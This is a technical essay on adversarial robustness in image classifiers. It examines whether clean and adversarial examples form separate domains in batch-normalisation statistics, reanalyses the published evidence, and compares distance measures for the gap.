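# The gap between clean and adversarial examples in feature statistics: how to measure it, and how pictures overstate it

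## Adversarial examples, feature statistics and the claim of two domains

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a neural network make a mistake on it. A photograph of a goldfinch with a faint pattern added to its pixels still looks like a goldfinch to a person, but an image classifier may give it a very different label. The unmodified photograph is the clean example. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about how much the two kinds of image differ inside the network. The numbers that a network computes for each kind might follow nearly the same distribution, or the distributions might differ so much that the two kinds count as separate domains, as photographs and line drawings do. The answer affects how people train networks to resist attack, and it depends a good deal on how they measure the difference.

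### Making an adversarial example

The change to the image has a limit, the perturbation budget ε. In the usual setting ε caps the change to any single pixel value, so at ε = 8/255 no value may move by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255 that most image files use. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition in full. Take an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. Then z is an adversarial example for x if z is a valid image, lies within ε of x, and receives some class other than c. (In practice people use the term more loosely, for whatever an attack returns, including the attempts that fail to fool the network.)

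*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such a small change can matter. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so ε = 8/255 can shift the sum by about 96 times the average size of a weight. A small ε therefore does not guarantee a small change in the network's internal values.

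Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this into an attack that takes one step: compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

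x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + a · sign(∇ₓ L) ]

where L is the loss, a is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget. PGD-10 means ten steps, PGD-2000 two thousand. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted one aims at a particular wrong class and so has the harder job. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

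PGD can fail, which makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced such failures to PGD's fixed step size and to its usual loss function, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. They developed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based method called FAB, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. They tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but two classifiers had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10%.

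### What batch normalisation computes and what it learns

The classifiers in this dispute are stacks of layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of learned filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, whose values are high where the filter's pattern occurs. These numbers are the network's features. A layer may have hundreds of channels, and their scales can drift as training changes the earlier layers.

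Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed to standardise each channel. Training feeds a network its images in batches. For each channel, a batch normalisation (BN) layer collects the values from every image in the batch and every position in the grid, takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replaces each value x by

γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Software adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With 128 images and a 32 by 32 grid, one μ and one σ summarise 131,072 values.

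The symbols in this formula have two origins, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. The normalisation statistics, μ and σ, are measured from the input images and change as soon as the images do. The affine parameters, γ and β, are weights. Each channel has one pair, which is learned along with the filters and stays fixed after training, whatever images come in. Ioffe and Szegedy added them so that standardising would not restrict what a layer can represent. If training arrives at γ = σ and β = μ, the layer restores the original values.

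But the μ and σ of a layer midway through the network depend on the images and also on the filters, γ and β of every earlier layer, because those layers produce its input.

There are also two versions of μ and σ. Batch statistics come from the batch in hand. A network in use may receive one image at a time, and its answer ought not to depend on which other images happen to accompany it. So during training each BN layer also keeps running statistics, a moving average that it updates after every batch by

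new value = (1 − k) × old value + k × batch value

for some small k. At test time the layer treats the running statistics as constants.

The programmer chooses which images feed that average. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), for instance, the attack runs against the network using its running statistics, while the training loss uses the batch statistics of the resulting adversarial images. Those images dominate the running statistics of the finished network. In other networks, the stored μ and σ may describe clean images or a mix of the two. Anyone who reads them off a trained network has to find out which images went into them.

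### Training on both kinds of image

The main defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. Mądry and colleagues set this up as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each image x with label y, the inner step searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on that perturbed image. Clean images are only starting points for the attack, and the training loss doesn't include them.

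Hybrid adversarial training keeps them in. Its loss is a weighted sum,

α · L(clean image) + (1 − α) · L(adversarial image)

so that α = 1 gives ordinary training and α = 0 gives the scheme of Mądry and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues used this loss with α = 0.5. It was their first guess, it worked well enough, and they saw no need to try others. The studies at the centre of the present dispute kept the value, so clean and adversarial terms count equally.

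Hybrid training is meant to produce a network that does well on both clean and adversarial images. It had looked promising on small problems. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues even reduced the error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. It worked less well on large datasets.

### The hypothesis of 2019

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019; ICLR 2020) studies which ingredients of adversarial training matter on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, at ε = 16/255, using a 30-step PGD attack to generate the adversarial images. Their evaluation, which predates AutoAttack, used targeted PGD with randomly chosen target classes and up to 2,000 steps.

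Xie and Yuille base their argument on three of their networks. The first was trained on clean and adversarial images with ordinary BN, and the second on adversarial images only. The third was trained on both kinds of image, with a separate set of BN layers for each, but shared filters and everything else. They called this arrangement mixture BN, though it is now usually called dual BN. Nobody can tell at test time whether an image is adversarial, so the tester has to pick one set of BN layers. The figures below use the adversarial set.

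| Training of ResNet-152 (Xie and Yuille) | Clean accuracy | Against PGD-10 | Against PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial, one set of BN layers | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial, separate BN layers | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |

Removing the clean images from training nearly doubled accuracy against 2,000 steps of PGD (PGD-2000). The network with mixed training and ordinary BN did best against ten steps, and its weakness appeared only in longer attacks. As clean images were removed, accuracy against PGD-2000 first fell, to 15.3% with 60% of them still in, and then rose.

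Separate BN layers recovered almost all of the loss without removing any clean images. When Xie and Yuille switched the same network to its clean set of BN layers, it scored 79.3% on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images.

Xie and Yuille explained these results by proposing that "clean images and adversarial images are drawn from two different domains". Earlier work had found that adversarial images have noisier features, and several groups had built classifiers that could tell the two kinds apart. BN pools its statistics over the whole batch, and Ioffe and Szegedy had said that it standardises values as long as the members of the batch come from the same distribution. Suppose that in some channel the clean images have mean 0, the adversarial images have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A half-and-half batch then has mean 1 and standard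 deviation 1.41. After standardisation the clean values centre on −0.71 and the adversarial values on +0.71, and neither group has the intended mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Xie and Yuille inferred that such mixed statistics were the obstacle to robustness. As support, they cited a plot of 20 channels in which the running statistics of the two sets of BN layers were well apart.

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used the same idea for the opposite purpose, to improve accuracy on clean images. They added adversarial examples to the training data and again gave them their own BN layers. Their EfficientNet-B7 network reached 85.2% on ImageNet, against 84.5% with ordinary training. They too attributed the failure of earlier attempts to a "distribution mismatch", although their attacks changed pixel values by at most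 4 out of 255.

Xie and Yuille themselves reported an exception that does not quite fit this. At ε = 8/255, a network with ordinary BN could train on both clean and adversarial images and still withstand strong attacks. Others had seen the same on the smaller datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Xie and Yuille suggested that weaker perturbations and simpler images produce a smaller gap, which a network can bridge with one representation. This may well be right, but they offered it as an intuition and did not measure the gap in those settings. Without a measurement, the reasoning is close to circular, because the gap is meant to explain whether training succeeds, yet the only evidence that the gap is small is that training succeeded.

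The choice of attack may also partly explain the exception. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) used an untargeted attack, under which a ResNet-50 with ordinary BN lost nearly all its robustness on ImageNet at only 4/255.

### Three claims under one name

Xie and Yuille argued that a network needs separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images because their features differ so much. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, argued that most of the gap in Xie and Yuille's 2019 plot came from the different affine parameters of the two sets of batch normalisation layers, and that the features of clean and adversarial images are much closer than they appear there.

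The two papers are not quite directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and the much smaller ResNet-18, and Xie and Yuille had already expected a smaller gap on some datasets, including CIFAR-10. "Two domains" can also mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

The claim that clean and adversarial examples form two domains can mean merely that their distributions are not identical, which is a weak claim. An attack pushes nearly every image in a direction chosen to disturb the network, so the features would be unlikely to keep exactly the same distribution. The right evidence is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector built on such statistics. On CIFAR-10 it caught every batch of PGD examples at ε = 4/255, while raising a false alarm on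 fewer than 10% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a slightly different set of clean photographs. The difference is therefore detectable even at a small budget. But given enough data, a good test will detect a difference of almost any size, so a positive result does not show how large the difference is.

People who speak of two domains usually mean that the distributions lie far apart. Supporting that claim requires measuring the distance between them and comparing it with the distance between two other sets of images whose difference readers already understand. *UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026) trains one network on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and colour photographs, which few would object to calling different domains, and gives each dataset its own BN layers. It lists dual BN for clean and adversarial images among the forerunners of its method, but the shared method does not show that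 a perturbed photograph is as far from its original as a photograph is from a handwritten digit. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for detecting unusual images, still invokes the "two-domain hypothesis" by name and regards it as "empirically proved" by feature statistics from different layers. Differing statistics establish that the distributions differ, but the size of the difference has to be measured separately.

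Finally, the phrase can mean that the difference between the distributions causes joint training to fail. The distance between them is not enough to establish this, because a small shift might do damage if it fell on channels that matter for the decision, and later layers might compensate for a large one. Testing the claim requires an experiment that separates the statistics, changes nothing else, and checks whether robustness returns under a strong attack. The dual BN network of Xie and Yuille comes close, but its second set of BN layers adds a second γ and β as well as a second μ and σ, so the rise from 20.9% to 38.3% could come from either pair.

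## Compute both sets of statistics with the same parameters

Because of the second γ and β, the 2019 plot that Xie and Yuille cited is also weaker evidence of two domains. The plot compares clean images in one network with adversarial images in a slightly different one. Measuring how an attack changes a network's features requires sending both sets of images through the same network.

### The plot of 2019

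Xie and Yuille randomly picked 20 channels from one residual block (a short group of layers with a shortcut around it) in a ResNet-152 with dual BN. For each channel, they plotted the running mean and running variance stored by each set of BN layers. Both statistics tended to be larger in the adversarial set, which seemed to fit the earlier finding that adversarial examples produce noisier features.

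Xie and Yuille stressed that the clean and adversarial images had passed through the same convolutional filters, so any difference in their statistics would seem to come only from the images. They concluded that current networks fail to learn one representation for both kinds. They contrasted this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. People who train such networks sometimes also keep real and generated images in separate batches, but their statistics usually converge when training succeeds. In the dual BN network, the clean and adversarial statistics still differed at the end of training.

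The network's branches share filters, but each branch has its own set of BN layers, with its own affine parameters γ and β. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the difference in the plot could therefore come from the images, the affine parameters, or both, and that Xie and Yuille had considered only the images.

In the companion paper on image recognition, Xie and colleagues introduced the extra BN layers only to keep the statistics separate, and they recommended another set for each additional kind of image, such as distorted photographs. Their whole argument is about μ and σ. But in software, a BN layer normally comes with its own γ and β, so duplicating the layer duplicates those too.

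### How γ and β get into the statistics

A BN layer computes μ and σ before it applies its own γ and β, so its statistics can depend on the γ and β of earlier layers but not on its own. In a typical residual block, the output of one BN layer passes through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and then through a convolution before it reaches the next BN layer. Changing γ and β in the earlier layer therefore changes the μ and σ that the later layer computes on the same images.

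At a network's first BN layer, the two branches differ only in the images they receive, because only a convolution with shared filters comes before it. In every later layer, the images and the parameters both contribute to the difference. In the usual numbering of a ResNet-152, the block that Xie and Yuille sampled has at least ten BN layers before it.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Take one channel that an early BN layer has just standardised, so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The clean branch then applies γ = 1 and β = 0, and the adversarial branch applies γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5. The next convolution multiplies the result by a weight of 2. (The example leaves out the ReLU and all other channels.) For clean images, the next BN layer then measures a mean of

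2 × (1 × 0 + 0) = 0 in the clean branch,

2 × (1.5 × 0 + 0.5) = 1.00 in the adversarial branch.

Suppose that adversarial images raise this mean by 0.05 in either branch.

| Mean at the next BN layer | Parameters of the clean branch | Parameters of the adversarial branch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial images | 0.05 | 1.05 |

A plot like the one from 2019 compares the top left cell (0.00) with the bottom right cell (1.05). A matched comparison uses two cells from the same column, either 0.00 and 0.05 or 1.00 and 1.05. The attack therefore accounts for about a twentieth of the difference in the plot (0.05 of the 1.05), and the parameters account for the rest.

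The same clean images also differ in spread, with a standard deviation of 2 in the clean branch and 3 in the adversarial branch, so the running variances would be 4 and 9. Xie and Yuille saw larger means and variances on the adversarial side and took them for a property of adversarial images. Different parameters in the two branches could produce the same pattern, although they may not have done so in that network.

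Some differences of this kind don't even affect what the network computes. Take two BN layers with a ReLU and a convolution between them, and multiply γ and β of the earlier one by 3. Every value that reaches the later layer triples, and so do its μ and σ. The standardised value is

(3x − 3μ) / 3σ = (x − μ) / σ

which is what it was before. So two branches could give every image the same label and still have very different running statistics.

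Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, examined BN layers that they had retrained on adversarial images. The affine parameters γ and β had moved closer to zero, but the variances had also shrunk, so the change in γ and β alone didn't show that the network behaved differently. They therefore treated each BN layer as one operation, mz + b, where z is the input, m = γ/σ and b = β − γμ/σ. Comparing only μ and σ can mislead too, because the layer's output also depends on γ and β.

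### Four sets of statistics instead of two

Dual BN training stores clean statistics from the clean branch and adversarial statistics from the adversarial branch. To separate the two sources, Zhang and colleagues also computed clean statistics from the adversarial branch and adversarial statistics from the clean branch, which they called recalibrated statistics. They sent clean images through the adversarial branch and adversarial images through the clean branch for several passes over the data, until the running averages settled.

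Write S(images, parameters) for the statistics of a channel. The difference in the original plot then splits into two parts:

S(adv, adv) − S(clean, clean) = [S(adv, adv) − S(clean, adv)] + [S(clean, adv) − S(clean, clean)]

The left bracket isolates the effect of the images, and the right bracket that of the parameters. Sending adversarial images through the clean branch gives a second way to split the difference. The effect of the images may differ between the two splits, because the adversarial branch has learned to resist attacks and may respond to them less, so both matched comparisons are worth reporting.

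The experiment used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues plotted 20 random channels from the second BN layer of the first residual block. The stored statistics of the two branches were apart, as in the plot of 2019. Clean and adversarial statistics from the same branch nearly coincided, and this held for both branches. The same images in different branches gave widely different statistics. A separate plot of γ and β confirmed that the two branches had learned different values. (The notation, with one label for the images and another for the parameters, is easy to misread, and the caption of the plot is the best guide to which pairs match.)

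They then compared distributions in every layer of the network using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one distribution must move to become another. When they computed both sets of statistics with the adversarial branch's parameters, the distance between clean and adversarial statistics was close to zero in every layer. The distance between the two branches' values of γ and β was clearly above zero in every layer.

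The plot of 20 channels is better evidence than the layer-by-layer figure because it shows the same quantity changing a lot when the parameters change and very little when the images change. The layer-by-layer figure compares distances in μ and σ with distances in γ and β. These are different quantities on different scales, so the distances in γ and β are no guide to whether those in μ and σ are small. The figure also covers only the adversarial branch. The clean branch has almost no resistance to attack, and its features could well move more in the later layers.

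The original plot is evidence that clean and adversarial images affect a network's training differently, but it is poor evidence about the distance between their features. The two sets of BN layers do the same job in the same network and differ in training only in the images they receive, so if their parameters end up far apart, the images must have caused it. But the parameters follow the gradient of the loss, and an attack searches for small changes that have a large effect on the loss. Two sets of images can therefore have nearly the same feature means and still push γ and β in different directions.

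### Limits of the reanalysis

The objection applies to the 2019 plot because the ResNet-152 also had two sets of affine parameters. The reanalysis doesn't show how much of the 2019 gap those parameters explain, because it used a different dataset and network. It also plotted an early layer, which has only two BN layers before it in a standard ResNet-18. Differences caused by the parameters have more room to build up in a deeper layer, and so do real differences between the images. The captions of the new figures don't state the perturbation budget, and the paper trains networks at both 8/255 and 16/255.

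A direct test would repeat the four-way comparison on a dual BN ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. Once the network is trained, this takes little compute, since it needs only an attack and some forward passes. No one seems to have published such a test. Xie and Yuille built on a publicly available training pipeline, which would help. Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, gives no link to code.

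The older reading is still in use. *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) assumes that adversarial examples have different BN statistics and that these statistics cause the loss of accuracy. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) gives adversarial images their own BN layers because of an "inherent domain shift". Both cite earlier work for this point, so neither counts as a further measurement of the gap.

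Zhang and colleagues' recalibration method has a more serious limit. According to their appendix, they simulated how dual BN computes its running means during training. This suggests that the BN layers were in training mode, in which each layer standardises its input by the μ and σ of the current batch. If so, every earlier BN layer standardised the adversarial images by their own statistics, removing any shift in mean or scale that had built up.

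The invented channel shows what this does. Suppose that the adversarial images arrive at the early BN layer with a mean 0.2 standard deviations above that of the clean images. If the network uses frozen μ and σ that describe clean images, the shift survives standardisation, and in the adversarial branch the next layer measures

2 × (1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1.60

against 1.00 for clean images. In training mode the early layer subtracts the adversarial images' own mean, which brings them back to 0. The next layer then measures 1.00 for both kinds, and a gap of 0.60 has vanished from the record.

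In a real network, some of the gap would remain. A ReLU's output depends on the whole shape of its input distribution, and the output of a filter that combines several channels depends on the correlations between them, so equal means and standard deviations in one layer do not guarantee equal ones in the next. Still, if the BN layers were in training mode, distances near zero in all layers show only that each layer adds little new shift after the earlier ones have corrected for theirs. They don't show how far the features would drift without that correction.

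Training mode is the right choice for checking the 2019 plot, because Xie and Yuille's stored statistics also came from batches that were either all clean or all adversarial, and each layer standardised each batch by that batch's own μ and σ. Frozen statistics are better for describing a network in use.

The two-domain hypothesis was meant to explain the failure of networks trained with a single set of BN layers. In those networks, clean and adversarial images share the same μ and σ, so a shift between them passes on to the next layer, much as it does with frozen statistics. The near-zero distances therefore don't show how large the gap is in these networks.

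Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy under attack hardly changed in the adversarial branch when they froze the recalibrated clean statistics there. A drift that did serious damage should have shown up in this test, so a large hidden drift is less worrying, at least in that branch. But the result concerns the gap's effect rather than its size, so a drift could still be large and harmless.

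The branch the attack targeted also matters, because images that fool one branch may have less effect on the other. The appendix states which images went through which branch, but not which branch was attacked. If the adversarial images in the clean branch came from an attack on the adversarial branch, the clean-branch comparison may understate the gap.

### Measurements inside a single network

A network with only one set of BN layers uses the same parameters for clean and adversarial examples. Several groups have found differences between clean and adversarial statistics in such networks, but each comparison has its own weakness.

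In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) used PGD to attack a trained ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 validation images. For each batch of attacked images, they measured the mean and variance of every channel and subtracted the running statistics that the network had stored in training. The statistics differed, and each channel's difference tended to be similar across batches, which random variation between batches would not produce. The size of the difference varied with the attack.

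Different affine parameters can't explain this, but the comparison has another mismatch. It compares batches of attacked validation images with a moving average over training images, and clean validation batches may differ from that average too. The accuracy figures from Awais and colleagues suggest that they do. When the network used the current batch's statistics instead of the stored ones, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Xie and Yuille similarly found that, in a network trained only on adversarial images, the batch means almost equalled the running means, but the batch and running variances still differed in some channels. The plot from Awais and colleagues needs a second set of lines for the same validation images without the attack.

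Walter and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, froze all its weights, and let the BN layers re-estimate μ and σ from PGD images at ε = 8/255. This change in statistics alone raised the error on clean images from 4.11% to 6.44%, or to 6.33% when they reset the old statistics first.

Even this may overstate the effect of the attack. The statistics could have changed partly because the original training used AutoAugment, which applies strong random changes to images, while the images for the new estimate were only randomly cropped and flipped. Walter and colleagues write that they found no "recognizable difference in the statistics or parameter distributions across layers". This could mean that the statistics hardly changed, or that no layer stood out. Even on the first reading, the means of individual channels can change while the distribution of means across the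 layer stays the same.

*Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures the statistics of single images in an adversarially trained variant of ResNet-18. For each CIFAR-10 image, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the features over all positions, then averages each over 512 channels. It does this for clean images, for images from a 100-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, and for images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which treats the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. Both attacks shifted the distributions and narrowed them, so the attacked images differed less from one another than the clean ones did.

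This is a shift in one network with one set of parameters, so the gap does not vanish entirely when the parameters match. The direction of the change is interesting too. The variance that a BN layer measures over a batch has two parts:

σ² = (average variance within an image) + (variance of the image means)

Wang and colleagues argue from theory and from their plots that both parts tend to shrink under attack. If this holds for each channel, the BN variance must shrink too, but Xie and Yuille found larger variances on the adversarial side. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the datasets, networks and layers differ, and averaging over 512 channels can hide channels that change in the opposite direction. Still, a larger running variance doesn't seem to be a general property of adversarial images, and in the 2019 plot it may have come from the parameters.

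### A procedure for a matched comparison

1. **Fix the network.** Freeze the filters, γ, β and the stored μ and σ. In a network with dual BN, choose one branch and use it for both kinds of image, then repeat everything in the other branch.

2. **Attack that same network.** Take a set of clean images without random augmentation, and compute the adversarial version of each one against the branch under study, with its BN layers in the mode used for the measurement. Record the attack, the number of steps and ε. Using the same photographs on both sides also keeps differences in subject matter out of the comparison.

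3. **Record the input of each BN layer.** The values have to come from before the layer standardises them. For each channel, add up the values and their squares over the whole set and compute the mean and variance at the end. A moving average is noisier than it looks. With k = 0.1, a common default, it is only about as precise as a plain average over 19 batches, however long it runs.

4. **Subtract channel by channel and divide by the clean standard deviation.** This removes the effect of a mere rescaling in an earlier layer. In the invented example, the matched difference of 0.05 in the adversarial branch comes to less than 2% of the channel's standard deviation of 3.

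5. **Measure clean images against clean images.** Split the clean set in half and compare the halves in the same way. If the stored training statistics serve as the reference for adversarial images, compare clean test images with them as well.

6. **Repeat with the BN layers in training mode, on a copy of the network.** Training mode overwrites the stored statistics, hence the copy. Put only one kind of image in each batch. The frozen network gives the shift that accumulates up to each layer, and this run gives what is left after every earlier layer has standardised it. For a claim about training on both kinds with one set of BN layers, fill each batch half with clean and half with adversarial images, and record the statistics of the two halves separately.

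## Choose a distance and know what it measures

A matched comparison produces two sets of values for each channel, one from the clean images and one from the adversarial images. A researcher then has to choose a distance to measure the gap between them. Each of the several distances in use responds to some kinds of change and misses others, so two groups could measure the same network correctly and still disagree about whether it has a gap.

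### One channel, several distances

Suppose a channel's values are normally distributed on both clean and adversarial images, with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 1.00 on clean images and mean 0.56 and standard deviation 1.08 on adversarial images.

To compute the Wasserstein distance for a single channel, sort both sets of values and move the lowest onto the lowest, the second lowest onto the second lowest, and so on. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average length of these moves. The 2-Wasserstein distance squares the lengths, averages them and takes the square root, so long moves count for more. Between two normal distributions it has a simple formula:

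W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

For the example channel, the squared distance is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, so the distance is 0.10. The 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.08. The formula uses only the mean and standard deviation, so it gives zero for two distributions that share both, even if one has a single peak and the other has two. A distance computed from the sorted values detects this difference.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of any two values. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, estimate its square from pairs of different images, in effect as

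MMD² = mean k(clean, clean) + mean k(adv, adv) − 2 × mean k(clean, adv)

The result is positive when values resemble others of their own kind more than values of the other kind. The usual choice is a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/2h²), which is near 1 when a and b are much closer together than the width h and near 0 when they are much further apart. With this kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But its size depends heavily on h. For the example channel, MMD is 0.042 with h = 1 and 0.006 with h = 10.

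With a linear kernel, which multiplies the two values, MMD measures only the difference between the means and ignores the spread. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018) used MMD to compare the mean vectors of the logits (a classifier's scores for each class) and added a separate distance for their covariances. The two distances together are enough if the logits follow a normal distribution, as the paper assumed.

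The energy distance needs no kernel width:

E² = 2 × mean |clean − adv| − mean |clean − clean′| − mean |adv − adv′|

The primes mark a second image of the same kind. If clean and adversarial values have the same distribution, a clean value is on average as far from an adversarial value as from another clean value, so the terms cancel. Some software returns E and some returns E².

| Distance for the example channel | Value |
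|---|---|
| Difference between the means (MMD with a linear kernel) | 0.060 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.081 |
| 2-Wasserstein | 0.100 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, h = 1 | 0.042 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, h = 10 | 0.006 |
| Energy distance, E | 0.061 |
| Energy distance, E² | 0.004 |

The largest value is more than 20 times the smallest, for the same channel and the same attack.

### Small shifts add up

A shift of this size in one channel is almost useless for telling clean and adversarial images apart. If the shift is still 0.06 and both standard deviations are 1, the best rule is to call a value adversarial when it lies above the midpoint between the two means. This rule is right 51% of the time when half the images are adversarial.

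But a layer has many channels. If d independent channels all shift by 0.06, the sum of their values shifts by 0.06d, while the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √d. The best possible accuracy is then

Φ(0.06√d / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Channels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 512 | 75% |
| 4,096 | 97% |

A detector can therefore separate clean and adversarial images well even when the gap in every channel is small, so a detector that catches most adversarial images doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues.

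The gap can look small even for the layer as a whole. With 4,096 channels, the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two joint distributions is 0.06 × 64 = 3.84, which is 4% of the typical distance between two unrelated clean images (about 90). The ratio is the same with 512 channels, although the best accuracy is then only 75%.

The table assumes independent channels, but real channels are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1 and all channels shift in the same direction, accuracy never passes 54%, however many channels there are. If half of them shift up and half shift down, the same correlation makes accuracy slightly higher than it would be with independent channels, and 512 channels give 76%. The arithmetic therefore shows how well small shifts can separate clean from adversarial examples, but finding out how well they do so in a given network requires training a classifier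 on its features.

An attack can also change the correlations themselves. Take two channels with standard deviation 1 whose correlation is 0.8 on clean images and −0.8 on adversarial images. Each channel on its own has the same distribution in both sets, so the per-channel distances are zero, but the 2-Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions is 1.26.

The detector in *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (2023) represents the network as a graph, computes a 1-Wasserstein distance for each node and adds up the distances. The paper notes that a joint distance over all nodes was also possible. The sum is much easier to estimate, because a joint distance has to account for the whole covariance matrix, which for 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries.

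### Pooling the channels

Zhang and colleagues don't give the formula for their layer-by-layer Wasserstein distances, which matters because a channel has only one γ in each branch, so γ has no distribution over images. A Wasserstein distance between two sets of γ must either treat the channels of a layer as the sample or reduce to the plain difference in each channel.

These two readings can give very different distances. Suppose a layer has two channels, whose means are 0 and 1 on clean images and 1 and 0 on adversarial images. A channel-by-channel comparison shows that both means have moved by 1. If the calculation pools the channels, it compares the set {0, 1} with the set {1, 0}, and the distance is zero.

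An exact swap is unlikely in a real network, but changes in different channels may well partly cancel when the channels are pooled. Suppose the means of a layer's many channels follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the attack moves each mean up or down at random by about 0.1. The standard deviation of the pooled means rises only to about 1.005, so the pooled 2-Wasserstein distance is about 0.005, a twentieth of the typical change in a channel.

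A pooled distance can never exceed the corresponding average over channels, because the Wasserstein distance takes the minimum over all ways to move the values, including pairing each channel with itself. A clearly positive pooled distance is therefore good evidence that corresponding channels differ, but one near zero is poor evidence that they agree. If Zhang and colleagues pooled the channels, their finding about γ and β still holds, but their near-zero distances for μ and σ are much less informative. Their plot of 20 channels doesn't have this problem, since it compares each channel with itself.

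*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) studies attacks on networks that adjust to the data they receive in use. It states its formula, which takes the 1-Wasserstein distance between histograms of the BN statistics from benign and malicious inputs and divides it by the range of the benign histogram. The distance stayed low in most layers and jumped in the last few. The formula has two weaknesses. A histogram of a layer's means doesn't record which channel each mean came from, and dividing by the range gives outliers a lot of influence. If one extreme channel widens the range from 2 to 20, the reported distance shrinks tenfold.

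### Comparing images in pairs

Paired measures use the information about which adversarial image came from which clean one, which Wasserstein distance, MMD and energy distance all discard. The simplest are the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors of a pair and their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used both measures and got similar plots, but it points out that two vectors in the same direction have a cosine distance of zero whatever their lengths. The cosine distance would therefore be zero for an attack that halved every feature.

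Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of pairs. Put the clean features in a matrix X and the adversarial features in a matrix Y, with one row per image in the same order, and subtract the mean of each column. Then

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the adversarial images resemble one another in the same pattern as their clean originals do, and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It doesn't change if one rotates all the features or multiplies them by a constant, which *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) counts among its advantages.

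CKA's subtraction of the means is a serious limitation here. *MIPIC* (2026), a paper on compact representations, notes that this step removes mean effects. A shift of 0.06 in all 4,096 channels, which lets a classifier reach 97%, leaves CKA at exactly 1, so CKA can be high even when the gap in BN means is large. Conversely, if an attack gave every image the features of some other clean image, chosen at random, the distribution of features and every BN statistic would stay the same, but CKA would fall to nearly 0.

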